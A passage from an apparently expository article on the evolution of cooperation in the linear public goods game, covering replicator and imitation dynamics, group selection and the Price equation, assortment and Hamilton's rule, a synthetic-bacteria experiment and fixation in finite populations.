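Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, obtain the same expressions by summing over the binomial distribution.

Defectors thus earn c(1 − r/N), the net cost of contributing, more than cooperators at every value of x. Both earn more as x rises. When 90 percent of the population cooperates, defectors earn 2.16 and cooperators 1.76. When 10 percent do, defectors earn 0.24 and cooperators lose 0.16.

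This lead is smaller than the within-group gap of 1 because a cooperator's group contains, on average, one more cooperator than a defector's. One can also describe the same arithmetic as selection within groups opposing selection between groups.

### The decline of cooperators

The replicator equation turns these payoffs into a prediction over time. *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria* credits the equation to Taylor and Jonker, among others. For cooperators it reads

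dx/dt = x(P_C − P̄),

where P̄ is the population's average payoff, xP_C + (1 − x)P_D. Substituting this average gives P_C − P̄ = (1 − x)(P_C − P_D), and the difference between the two payoffs is already known. The result is

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)c(1 − r/N).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone plays the same strategy and largest when the population is evenly split, so selection is slow when either strategy is rare. With N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the share of cooperators falls at ten percentage points per time unit when x is 0.5, but at less than one point when x is 0.02.

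The equation is easiest to solve for the ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x). This ratio shrinks at the constant rate c(1 − r/N), just as a radioactive substance decays. In the example it halves about every 1.7 time units. If the share of cooperators starts at x₀, then after time t it is

x(t) = x₀ / (x₀ + (1 − x₀)e^(c(1 − r/N)t)).

This is a falling logistic curve, which starts gently, drops steeply through the middle and flattens out near zero. For cooperators to fall from 90 percent to 10 percent of the population, the ratio of cooperators to defectors must fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. The time this takes is ln 81, or about 4.39, divided by the net cost of contributing. That is about 11 time units when r = 3 and the net cost is 0.4, and about 44 when r = 4.5 and the net cost is 0.1.

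| Time | Cooperators, r = 3 | Average payoff, r = 3 | Cooperators, r = 4.5 | Average payoff, r = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.80 | 90% | 3.15 |
| 5 | 55% | 1.10 | 85% | 2.96 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.28 | 77% | 2.69 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 55% | 1.92 |
| 40 | below 0.001% | 0.00 | 14% | 0.50 |

A larger multiplication factor r slows the decline of cooperators, but they still disappear as long as r is below N, whatever their initial frequency. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, an interactive simulation with explanatory notes, shows cooperators disappearing even from populations in which they are very common at first.

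Hauert adds that cooperators die out sooner in larger groups, which is true if r stays the same. With r = 3 and c = 1, their share falls from 90 to 10 percent in 11 time units in groups of five, 6.3 in groups of ten and 4.5 in groups of a hundred. If r/N stays the same instead, group size has no effect on the speed of the decline.

### Selection lowers the population's own payoff

The average payoff in the second table comes from a simple formula. Each contribution adds (r − 1)c to the total, so if a fraction x cooperates, the average payoff is

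P̄ = (r − 1)cx

above the endowment. It falls in step with x. A population that starts with 90 percent cooperators and r = 3 earns an average of 1.80 per player, and almost nothing 20 time units later.

At any given time, defectors earn more than cooperators, but both earn less as defectors spread. Defectors earn 2.16 each when they are rare but only 0.24 once they make up 90 percent of the population, which is less than the 1.76 that cooperators earned at the start.

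Selection can lower the average payoff in the public goods game because each player's payoff depends on who else is in the population. If each type had a fixed payoff, the spread of the higher-earning type would raise the average. Here, the spread of defectors has two opposing effects. In the example with r = 3, when half the population cooperates, the shift of players to the higher-earning strategy raises the average by 0.04 per time unit, but the loss of their contributions lowers everybody's payoff by 0.24 per time unit, so the average falls by 0.20. The second effect is larger whenever r is greater than 1.

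### Why full defection is stable and full cooperation is not

A population made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors stays that way under the replicator equation, because x(1 − x) is zero and there is nobody from whom to inherit or copy the missing strategy. Both states are therefore rest points, but they differ in whether a few individuals with the missing strategy would spread.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does better than any alternative adopted by a small enough share of the population. *Why multilingual, and how to keep it*, which applies evolutionary games to languages, explains that under the replicator equation, a population playing such a strategy returns to it after a small disturbance.

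Defection passes this test when r < N. In the example with r = 3, if one percent of a population of defectors starts to cooperate, the remaining defectors earn 0.024 each and the cooperators lose 0.376 each. Newcomers who cooperate only some of the time also do worse, because a player who cooperates with probability p earns 0.4p less than a defector.

Defectors spread through a population of cooperators unless they die out by chance while they are still rare. If one percent of the population starts to defect, the defectors earn 2.376 and the cooperators 1.976. The defectors reach half the population in about 11.5 time units, or about 35 if they start as one in a million.

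In the others-only game, defectors earn c more than cooperators at every value of r. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, accordingly find that full defection is always stable and full cooperation always unstable. Raising r increases payoffs in a cooperative population but does not stop defectors from spreading.

### At r = N and above

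In the self-returning game, the net cost of contributing is zero at r = N, so dx/dt is zero for every x. A population with 20 percent cooperators, for example, stays at 20 percent. Selection favors neither strategy, and in a finite population the number of cooperators changes only by chance.

When r exceeds N, the sign of the equation changes and cooperators spread. With r = 7 in groups of five, the net cost is −0.4, so the dynamics for r = 3 run in reverse and cooperators rise from 10 to 90 percent in about 11 time units. Full cooperation is evolutionarily stable and full defection is not. Defectors die out even though they still earn more than the cooperators in any mixed group. Hauert calls this by-product mutualism, because players invest for their own benefit and the gains to others are a side effect.

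Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) checked this switch by simulation in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*. They let 12,000 players revise their strategies one at a time and recorded the share of cooperators once the population settled. When every contribution added the same amount to the pool, the population jumped from full defection to full cooperation at r = N, and the results for different group sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against r/N. No mixture of the two strategies lasted on either side of the switch, though mixtures can last when returns are not linear.

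Only the final state changes abruptly at the threshold. Close to the threshold, the population changes very slowly in either direction. In groups of five, cooperators take about 2,200 time units to fall from 90 to 10 percent of the population when r = 4.99, and just as long to rise from 10 to 90 percent when r = 5.01.

### Does the result depend on how players change?

The replicator equation describes how a strategy's share changes but does not specify how individuals behave. Several rules of individual behavior lead to this equation or a similar one.

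One is proportional imitation, in which a player copies a higher earner with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Ishikawa and Fontanari divide the difference by the largest one that can occur, so that the probability never exceeds 1. In their simulations, each of the two players being compared has just played in one random group, so their payoffs depend partly on chance. In the group of five, a defector who met one cooperator earns 0.6 and may copy a cooperator who met three and earned 1.4. Switches from cooperation to defection outweigh these switches, and the net change is proportional to the difference in average payoffs, as in the replicator equation.

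The rule also sets the length of the time unit in generations, where a generation is the time in which each player has on average one chance to revise their strategy. In the group of five with r = 3, the largest possible payoff difference is 2.8, between a lone defector among four cooperators, who earns 2.4, and a lone cooperator, who loses 0.4. One time unit therefore equals 2.8 generations, and the fall from 90 to 10 percent cooperators takes about 31 generations.

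Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, proposed another rule, in which the player switches to the role model's strategy with a probability of one half, plus or minus an amount proportional to the payoff difference. Players therefore sometimes copy people who earn less than they do. At full strength of selection, these mistakes don't slow the dynamics, because random switches from cooperation to defection and back cancel out, and the large-population limit is again the replicator equation. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) uses this rule in a model whose largest payoff difference is 3.5, and converts one generation to 1/3.5, or about 0.286, time units.

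Under the Fermi rule, a player with average payoff P copies a role model with average payoff P′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−w(P′ − P))),

where w, the strength of selection, sets how much payoffs matter. At w = 0 every decision is a coin toss. In a large population, as Hauert and McAvoy show, the change in x is x(1 − x) multiplied by tanh(w(P_C − P_D)/2). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same sign as the number inside it and never goes beyond 1 or −1. Since defectors lead by a constant amount, the curve is still a falling logistic. When w is small it is the replicator equation on a slower clock. When w is very large, the speed reaches a ceiling and no longer depends on r. At that point players copy anyone who earns more, however small the difference, which Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund call the "imitate the better" rule.

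Another rule is best reply, in which players who revise switch to whichever strategy currently has the higher payoff. When r < N that is always defection, so cooperators decline at the rate at which players revise. In a population made up entirely of cooperators, imitators have no defector to copy and keep cooperating, whereas players who can work out the best reply begin to defect at once.

### The Moran process and the endowment

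In the Moran process each offspring replaces a random member of the population. The large-population limit of the process is the adjusted replicator equation, which divides the rate of change by average fitness. If fitness is the endowment plus the gain from the game, this gives

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)c(1 − r/N) / (e + (r − 1)cx).

The denominator is always positive, so cooperators decline under the same condition as before, but it changes the shape of the curve. In the example with r = 3 and an endowment of 1, selection is slow when cooperators are common because the average payoff is high. Their share takes about 13.5 generations to fall from 90 to 50 percent, but only 8.4 to fall from 50 to 10 percent, because the average payoff is lower by then and the same difference of 0.4 has a larger effect.

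A larger endowment slows the decline of cooperators, which takes 22 generations with an endowment of 1, 121 with 10 and about 1,100 with 100. However, the endowment cancels out under imitation rules that depend only on payoff differences and in a Moran process with exponential fitness.

The next table compares the rules in groups of five with c = 1. It gives the number of generations cooperators take to fall from 90 to 10 percent of the population, assuming that players compare average payoffs.

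| Rule of change | r = 3, endowment 1 | r = 3, endowment 10 | r = 4.5, endowment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | 31 | 31 | 163 |
| Fermi rule, w = 1 | 22 | 22 | 88 |
| Imitate the better | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Best reply | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Moran process, fitness = endowment + gain | 22 | 121 | 121 |
| Moran process, exponential fitness, w = 1 | 11 | 11 | 44 |

The times range from about two generations to more than 160, but cooperators lose in every case. The endowment can affect which rule is faster. In the group of five with r = 3, the Moran process is faster than proportional imitation only if the endowment is below 1.8. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a two-person prisoner's dilemma with low baseline fitness and 200 players, 10 percent of whom started as defectors. Defection took over much faster under the Moran process than under their imitation rule.

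The biologist John Maynard Smith had asked whether the standard or the adjusted equation describes evolution better. Traulsen and colleagues answer that this depends entirely on how individuals reproduce or learn. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, confirm that the direction of change is generally the same under the Moran process and under imitation. They also prove that no pair of such processes moves at the same speed in every game, so the time scale of any one model should be interpreted with caution. Such differences between processes also affect the chance that a newcomer takes over a finite population.

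### Where the choice of rule does matter

All the rules in the table compare cooperators' earnings with defectors' earnings across the whole population. The outcome above r = N changes if players compare themselves only with members of their own group. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026) starts from a model in which people learn from their neighbors, and the learner and the role model belong to each other's groups. In the paper's well-mixed approximation, both players therefore have the same number of cooperators in their groups on average, so the defector earns more by the full within-group gap and the equation no longer depends on r.

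When learners imitate members of their own group, cooperators vanish at any value of r, even above N. With c = 1 and a Fermi rule of strength 1, cooperators fall from 90 to 10 percent of the population in about 9.5 generations, whether r is 3 or 30. Foster and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a population that shares a single pool. But in a large population where anyone may imitate anyone, a learner's role model will almost never come from the same group, so the threshold stays at r = N.

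Foster and colleagues also considered aspiration dynamics, in which players compare their own payoff with a fixed target and do not look at others. In their model, copying rules limit the long-run share of cooperators to one half, but this limit does not hold under aspiration dynamics.

The rules also agree partly because the game is simple. With two strategies in one population, the share of cooperators can only go up or down, so rules that agree on the direction of change lead to the same outcome. With more strategies, the rules can differ in more ways. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund compared the replicator equation, "imitate the better" and best reply in a public goods game where players could also punish defectors and sometimes knew one another's reputations. Under each rule, the population could end in cooperation or in defection, but the range of starting points that led to each outcome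 varied considerably between rules.

Traulsen and colleagues found an even sharper difference in the biologist Richard Dawkins's model of parental care, in which males and females are two interacting populations. The shares of the strategies cycle forever under the standard replicator equation but spiral in to a stable mixture under the adjusted equation.

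## Selection within groups and between groups

When r exceeds N, defectors disappear from a large well-mixed population even though they earn more than the cooperators in every mixed group. Hauert and colleagues explain this with an example of two groups of ten, in which each cooperator pays in $1 and r is 5. The first group has eight cooperators, so its pool grows from $8 to $40 and everyone receives $4. The second has two cooperators, so everyone receives $1.

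| | Cooperators | Defectors | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second group | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over both | | | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Defectors earn one dollar more than cooperators in each group, but cooperators earn more on average because eight of the ten cooperators are in the group with the large pool and eight of the ten defectors are in the group with the small one. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every part of a data set reverses in the total. Hauert and colleagues credit the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson with pointing out its relevance to cooperation.

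The reversal in this example comes from the uneven distribution of cooperators, not from a large r. With r = 5 in groups of ten, each cooperator would have gained 50 cents by defecting. If every group had five cooperators, cooperators would earn 1.50 and defectors 2.50.

### Splitting selection into two terms

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that can separate selection within groups from selection between them. Damore and Gore (2012), in *Understanding microbial cooperation*, derive the two-level form by applying the equation first to groups and then to the individuals inside them. The same steps work for the public goods game.

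If each cooperator is assigned the number 1 and each defector 0, the population average is x, the fraction of cooperators. Under the replicator equation, x changes at a rate equal to the covariance between a player's number and payoff, which measures how strongly cooperation is associated with higher payoffs. This covariance is the sum of a part between groups and a part within them.

Between groups, what counts is the average payoff of each group. If a fraction p of a group cooperates, its members earn (r − 1)cp on average, so groups with more cooperators earn more. The covariance of this payoff with p is (r − 1)c times the variance of p, which measures how much groups differ in composition. Random groups have a variance of x(1 − x)/N, and the first term is

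between groups: +(r − 1)c × x(1 − x)/N.

Within a group, defectors lead by c, and the covariance is −cp(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over random groups is x(1 − x)(N − 1)/N, which gives

within groups: −c × x(1 − x)(N − 1)/N.

The two terms add up to −x(1 − x)c(1 − r/N), which matches the replicator equation. With N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and half the population cooperating, selection between groups raises the share of cooperators by 0.1 per time unit and selection within groups lowers it by 0.2. The share therefore falls by 0.1 per time unit.

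The multiplication factor appears only in the between-group term, because the within-group gap is c at any r. Group size affects both terms. The next table keeps r at 3, c at 1 and x at 0.5.

| Group size N | Between groups | Within groups | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.250 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| 3 | +0.167 | −0.167 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.100 | −0.200 | −0.100 |
| 10 | +0.050 | −0.225 | −0.175 |
| 100 | +0.005 | −0.248 | −0.243 |

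Large random groups all have nearly the same composition as the population, so selection has few differences between groups to act on. Small groups differ more by chance, so cooperators can recover when many players opt out of the game and only small groups form.

In any groups, random or not, the two terms balance when the variance between groups is 1/r of the total variance, x(1 − x), and cooperators gain when it is larger. In random groups the between-group share is 1/N, so cooperators gain only if r exceeds N. In the two groups of ten, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance between groups is 0.09, or 36 percent of the total. Cooperators needed more than 20 percent to gain, and random groups of ten would have had 10 percent.

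### Why the groups have to mix again

Damore and Gore point out that the Price equation gives the current speed and direction of selection but not its future path. If groups constantly re-form at random, this limitation doesn't matter, because x alone determines how much the groups differ. If groups stay together, their composition changes over time, and a gain for cooperators may not last.

Powers, Heys and Watson give an example in *How to Measure Group Selection in Real-world Populations*. Group A starts with two cooperators and four selfish individuals and grows to four and nine. Group B starts with four cooperators and two selfish individuals and grows to 16 and ten. The share of cooperators falls from 33 to 31 percent in A and from 67 to 62 percent in B, but rises from 50 to 51 percent overall because B has grown to twice the size of A. If the groups never dissolved, selfish individuals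 would eventually take over both. Cooperation can last only if the groups break up, mix and form again.

The example also shows that measuring such an effect depends on how the groups are averaged. The plain average of 31 and 62 percent is 46.5, which shows the decline inside the groups. Weighting each group by its size gives 51, the same as the total, and hides the decline. Sober and Wilson call this the averaging fallacy. For bacterial biofilms, which are dense layers of cells on a surface with no clear group boundaries, Powers and colleagues propose dividing the surface into equal squares and comparing the average share of cooperators per square with the share overall. If the first falls while the second rises, selection between neighborhoods is at work. Measuring the surroundings of each cell would not work, because crowded areas would count once for every cell in them.

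### Assortment

Groups differ more than they would by chance if cooperators tend to share groups with other cooperators. The assortment F is the probability that a groupmate is of the player's own type; otherwise, the groupmate is a random member of the population. If x is the fraction of cooperators in the population, a cooperator's groupmate cooperates with probability F + (1 − F)x, and a defector's groupmate with probability (1 − F)x. The difference between these probabilities is F for any x.

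A cooperator then has on average (N − 1)F more cooperators among the other members than a defector has, and each of them is worth rc/N. Cooperators gain when this advantage is larger than the net cost of contributing, c(1 − r/N). Rearranged, the condition is

F > (N − r) / (r(N − 1)).

For N = 5 and r = 3, the threshold is 1/6. If half the population cooperates and F is at this threshold, a cooperator has on average 2.33 cooperating groupmates and a defector has 1.67, and both earn exactly 1. Since x does not appear in the condition, cooperators spread from any starting share to the whole population if F stays constant above the threshold, and die out if it stays constant below. With F = 0.3, cooperators rise from 10 to 90 percent in about 14 time units.

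Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, reach the same condition by counting groupmates. Cooperators must have, on average, at least N/r − 1 more cooperating groupmates than defectors do, which is two thirds of a groupmate in the example. They also consider two extremes. In one, cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors, and cooperation spreads whenever r is greater than 1. In the other, every group contains exactly one cooperator, and cooperation never spreads. Even in groups of five with r = 7, every defector earns more than every cooperator, so defectors increase although r is larger than N. The threshold r > N therefore assumes random grouping, since other groupings can let cooperation spread when r is below N or stop it from spreading when r is above N.

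How group size changes the threshold depends again on whether r or r/N stays constant.

| Group size N | Threshold for F when r = 3 | Threshold for F when r/N = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

If r stays at 3 as the group grows, the required assortment rises towards 1/r, or one third. If r/N stays at 0.3, it falls almost to nothing, because a cooperator needs 2.33 more cooperating groupmates than a defector at every group size. That is most of the other members in a group of four but very few of them in a group of a hundred. For a good like street lighting, a slight tendency of contributors to live near one another could therefore provide enough assortment in a large town.

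Damore and Gore argue that every mechanism by which otherwise losing cooperators persist ultimately produces assortment. Kin discrimination does this, and it helps to maintain cooperative spore formation in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium purpureum*. Fixed networks of neighbors also produce assortment, and in *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (2025) it arises when cooperators move away from defectors. But keeping similar individuals together may also make them compete with one another for food and space, which can cancel the benefit. The threshold assumes that everyone competes with the whole population.

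### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

The condition on F is a form of Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton stated in 1964. Under this rule, selection favors a cooperative act if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness between the two individuals, exceeds the cost to the actor. *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* applies the rule to the linear public goods game. The cost is the net cost of contributing, and the benefit is the total that the other N − 1 members receive. In the group of five these are 0.4 and 2.4, so relatedness must exceed 0.4/2.4, or 1/6.

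Relatedness in this sense is a property of a population. Damore and Gore define it as the probability that a cooperator interacts with a cooperator minus the probability that a defector does, which is F. If ten bacterial strains each grow in their own test tube, relatedness is 1, and if every tube contains the same mixture of all ten, it is 0. Family ties are one source of relatedness. For a rare gene in a large population without inbreeding, relatedness is one half between siblings and one eighth between cousins. At r = 3, cooperation would therefore spread in groups of five siblings but not in groups of five cousins, where r would have to be above 3.33.

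Fletcher and Doebeli write the rule in another form, which counts the contributor as one of the recipients. The cost is the full contribution c, the benefit is all of rc, and relatedness is (1 + (N − 1)F)/N, which must exceed 1/r. This relatedness equals the share of variance that lies between groups. For random groups it is 1/N, compared with 0 in the earlier form, but both forms make the same prediction.

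In the others-only game the contributor bears the full cost c and the others receive rc, so F itself has to exceed 1/r. For r = 3 this threshold is 1/3, twice the threshold in the self-returning game with a group of five.

Helpers need not share the same gene for helping. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine bacteria that can produce a shared enzyme through either of two independent genes. If carriers of one gene live mostly with carriers of the other, both receive plenty of help, even though each mostly helps carriers of the other gene. The key requirement is for helpers to receive more help than non-helpers.

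### Altruism and group selection

A contributor gains by contributing when r exceeds N, and biologists disagree about whether this "weak altruism" is really altruism. Critics, including Leonard Nunney and John Maynard Smith, say it is not, because it can evolve in random groups and contributors sacrifice nothing when they come out ahead on their own contributions. Fletcher and Doebeli reply that weak altruists still give each groupmate more than they give themselves, and that their own positive return guarantees success only if groups form at random. Their counterexample is the group with a single cooperator and r = 7.

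The disagreement is over whether to compare contributors with their groupmates or with what they would have earned by defecting. Both sides accept the payoffs and the condition under which cooperators spread, so the question seems to be mostly one of definition. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, add that the usual labels are based only on an act's direct effect on the actor. If they also included the help that returns to the actor through others, strong altruism could never evolve, because any trait that spreads would, by that measure, benefit the actor overall.

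The argument over the term "group selection" has lasted longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the 1960s G. C. Williams and Maynard Smith ended an uncritical tradition of explaining traits by the good of the species. They argued that group selection was inherently weak, and mathematical models appeared to show that it mattered only under a narrow range of conditions. The table of group sizes above is consistent with their view for large random groups.

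Others object that models of temporary groups contain no group selection, because the statement that groups with more cooperators do better can be rephrased as individuals with more cooperators around them doing better. Powers and colleagues accept this and remark that if individual selection could not account for the outcome, there would be no evolutionary explanation of it. They still describe the process in terms of groups because doing so identifies a real pattern, in which a type declines in every locality but rises overall. In the linear public goods game, the two descriptions always give the same answer because they add up the same payoffs in different ways. Damore and Gore consider kin selection and multilevel selection equivalent in the same way, if biologists apply both correctly and certain assumptions hold.

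### When random groups are enough

In Hamilton's 1975 model, selection acts first within groups and then between them. Members of a randomly formed group compete to become parents, and the altruists do worse. Groups with a higher total payoff then send more offspring into the pool from which the next groups form. Fontanari and Santos rewrote this model as a public goods game in which every individual has a baseline fitness of 1. If contributors share in the proceeds, rare cooperators increase when r exceeds N, as under the replicator equation. In the others-only game, Hamilton's case, the share of rare cooperators is multiplied by 1 − c each generation, so it shrinks.

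Both results assume that each offspring has one parent. Fontanari and Santos instead assumed that two different members of a group produce each offspring, which inherits the strategy of either with equal probability. When a cooperator is paired with a defector, both must be parents, so half their offspring cooperate and the defector has no advantage. Pairs of cooperators still have the most offspring, so cooperation spreads for any r above 1, even in the others-only game.

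The effect is much weaker in larger groups. With four members and a contribution of 0.1, rare cooperators can invade a population of defectors only if r exceeds 29.4, and with a contribution above 0.2 they cannot invade at any r. In large groups r must exceed about 2N². Fontanari and Santos suggest that such values might have occurred among early replicating molecules that shared enzymes, because enzymes can speed up reactions by many orders of magnitude. For most other public goods, such values look too high to be realistic.

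Cooperation can also evolve under less demanding conditions if groups last longer. Fletcher and Zwick (2007), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, found that both weak and strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups that persist for several generations before they mix. Suppose that M random individuals found a group, which then grows large. Two of its members descend from the same founder with a probability of about 1/M, so Damore and Gore put the assortment at 1/M. In a large group the threshold for F is close to 1/r, so cooperators gain if r exceeds the number of founders M, rather than the group size N. This estimate favors cooperators, because it ignores the share they lose to defectors while the group grows.

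### An experiment with two strains of bacteria

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced the effect in the laboratory. They engineered two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that differed only in whether they made a signaling molecule and a fluorescent marker. The molecule passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol, so it also protects cells that don't make it. Making the molecule and the marker slows a cell's growth.

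The researchers first checked that the molecule was a public good. In the antibiotic, cultures of non-producers alone grew more slowly than cultures of producers alone. Non-producers grew better when the researchers added either a synthetic version of the molecule or liquid in which producers had been growing.

In each of 21 trials, Chuang and colleagues prepared 12 cultures with between 0 and 100 percent producers and let them grow in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster than producers within each mixture. But mixtures that started with more producers grew much larger, with a correlation of 0.988 between the initial share of producers and the final size. In 19 of the trials, the researchers pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures and measured the overall share of producers, which had risen every time, by an average of 0.105 (standard deviation 0.011).

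In this part of the experiment, the researchers deliberately made the groups different. The ten mixtures ranged from about 10 to 95 percent producers, and differences between them accounted for about 32 percent of the total variance, roughly the same share as in randomly formed groups of three.

They next let chance create the differences. They diluted an even mixture until each of 288 small wells received only a few cells, and estimated the average from the number of wells that received none. The cells first multiplied without the antibiotic, filling each well with the descendants of its founders, and then grew in the antibiotic for 12 hours. The researchers then pooled all the wells and measured the share of producers again. The share increased when the average number of founders was small enough.

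Chuang and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using the pooled cells from each round to found the next. They started with 10 percent producers and an average of two to three founders per well. After five rounds, producers made up more than 95 percent of the population. The assortment came entirely from the small number of founders, not from producers recognizing or seeking out one another.

The result depends on timing and on repeated mixing. If the cultures grow until they run out of resources, a culture that began with 20 percent producers ends up about as large as one that began with 80 percent, so groups with more producers lose their advantage. Without regrouping, the gain is also temporary, as *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* reports for the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida*. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in living cells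 and can be strong, but not how often natural populations pass through such narrow bottlenecks at the right moments.

In 2010 Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler also used a synthetic microbial system to test Hamilton's rule. The conclusions such a test can support depend on how the experimenters define cost and benefit. Birch and Okasha (2015) distinguish a general version of the rule, which is always true, from an approximate one that assumes weak selection and a special one that needs further restrictive assumptions. The general version takes cost and benefit from a linear regression of fitness on an individual's own behavior and that of its partners. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* argues that testing this version is not meaningful, because no observation could violate it.

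In the linear public goods game, each contribution has the same cost and adds the same benefit in every group. Bacteria in an antibiotic do not follow this rule. Damore and Gore show that when an individual's fitness is not a linear function of the mix of others in its group, the measured cost and benefit change with the make-up of the groups, so they cannot be treated as fixed when predicting the next population. Assortment also becomes harder to summarize. A single number F is enough for linear games, but according to *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015), nonlinear games require the probability of every possible group composition.

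## Finite populations and chance

The replicator equation applies to a population so large that drawing one player into a group doesn't change the mix of the others, and the effects of chance average out. Neither condition holds for a hundred people or a small colony of cells. In a finite population, selection favors cooperators only if the multiplication factor r is somewhat larger than the group size N, but cooperators can still take over by chance when r is smaller than that.

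### One cooperator fewer to meet

Suppose that X of the Z players in a population cooperate, and that each player's N − 1 groupmates come at random from the other Z − 1. Statisticians call this sampling without replacement, since nobody can appear twice in the same group. A defector has X cooperators among the others, but a cooperator has only X − 1, because nobody can be their own groupmate. The average payoffs, leaving out the endowment, are

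defector: P_D = rc(N − 1)X / (N(Z − 1))

cooperator: P_C = rc(N − 1)(X − 1) / (N(Z − 1)) − c(1 − r/N)

The defector's lead, d, is the difference between them:

d = c(1 − r/N) + rc(N − 1)/(N(Z − 1)) = c(1 − r(Z − N)/(N(Z − 1))).

The number of cooperators, X, cancels out of the defectors' lead, d, so the lead is still the same however many players cooperate. In groups of five with r = 3 and c = 1, drawn from 100 players of whom half cooperate, a defector meets 2.02 cooperators on average and a cooperator meets 1.98. The defector earns 1.212 on average and the cooperator earns 0.788, so d is 0.424, compared with 0.4 in a very large population.

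The extra 0.024 is the average gain that one contribution gives the other members of the population. The contributor's four groupmates gain 0.6 each, or 2.4 in all, and 2.4 divided among the other 99 members is 0.024. Selection depends on relative payoffs, so this gain to others counts against the contributor. In a very large population, the average gain is too small to matter.

Cooperators do better than defectors when d is negative, which means

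r > N(Z − 1)/(Z − N).

This is the limit that Hauert and McAvoy give. For N = 5 and Z = 100 it is 5.21.

| Population size Z | Limit on r for groups of five | Defector's lead d when r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none is high enough | 1 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.880 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 6.33 | 0.526 |
| 100 | 5.21 | 0.424 |
| 1,000 | 5.02 | 0.402 |
| very large | 5 | 0.4 |

As the population grows from a single group to a very large size, defectors' average lead over cooperators falls from the within-group gap to the net cost of contributing. The effect depends on the size of the group relative to the population. In groups of ten drawn from 100 players, cooperators earn more than defectors only if r is above 11, a tenth more than N. In groups of 50, r must be above 99, almost twice N.

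The assortment condition leads to the same result. The probability that a groupmate cooperates is lower by 1/(Z − 1) for a cooperator than for a defector, so F = −1/(Z − 1). Random grouping in a finite population therefore puts cooperators at a slight disadvantage.

When r is between N and the finite limit, a player earns more by contributing, but selection favors withholding. With N = 5, Z = 100 and r = 5.1, a player who withholds a contribution of one unit loses 0.02. Each of the four groupmates loses 1.02, which averages 0.041 across the other 99 players in the population, so the withholder gains 0.021 relative to them. Withholding is therefore spite in the sense used earlier.

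The limit does not depend on how groups form, as long as everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Hauert and McAvoy also worked out a version in which every player hosts one game and invites N − 1 others at random. Each player then takes part in N games on average instead of one, so all payoffs are N times as large, but their order is the same.

### When the whole population is one group

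If Z equals N, everyone shares a single pool, and a defector earns c more than a cooperator, whatever the value of r. Hauert and McAvoy point out that Simpson's paradox can no longer help cooperators, because there are no other groups in which they could make up their losses.

Even when r is above N, imitation therefore moves the population toward a state in which everyone earns nothing, although each player could have gained by contributing at any point. Hauert and McAvoy mention climate change as a global problem that large interaction groups make harder. But the model's result depends on imitation within that one group, so it need not hold for a government that works out its own costs and benefits.

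### The chance that a single newcomer takes over

In a finite population, a player may copy someone who earns less, and a run of such chance events can eliminate the better strategy. If nobody switches to a strategy that has disappeared, the population eventually consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. The fixation probability is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population. Without selection, it is 1/Z, because each of the Z players is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everyone eventually shares.

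With selection, the calculation is short because the lead d is constant. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) gives the general method, which is as follows for the Fermi rule with selection strength w.

The number of cooperators changes only when a cooperator copies a defector or a defector copies a cooperator. Both pairings are equally likely, but a cooperator learning from a defector switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wd)), while a defector learning from a cooperator switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(wd)). The first probability is e^(wd) times the second, so when the number of cooperators changes, it is e^(wd) times as likely to fall as to rise.

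Let φ(X) be the chance that X cooperators eventually take over. This chance must equal the average of the chances after the next change, weighted by how likely each change is. Rearranged, this gives

φ(X + 1) − φ(X) = e^(wd) × (φ(X) − φ(X − 1)).

Each additional cooperator thus raises the chance of a takeover by e^(wd) times as much as the one before. Since φ(0) is 0, the first step is φ(1), the second is φ(1)e^(wd), and so on. The Z steps add up to 1, because φ(Z) is 1:

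φ(1) × (1 + e^(wd) + e^(2wd) + … + e^((Z−1)wd)) = 1.

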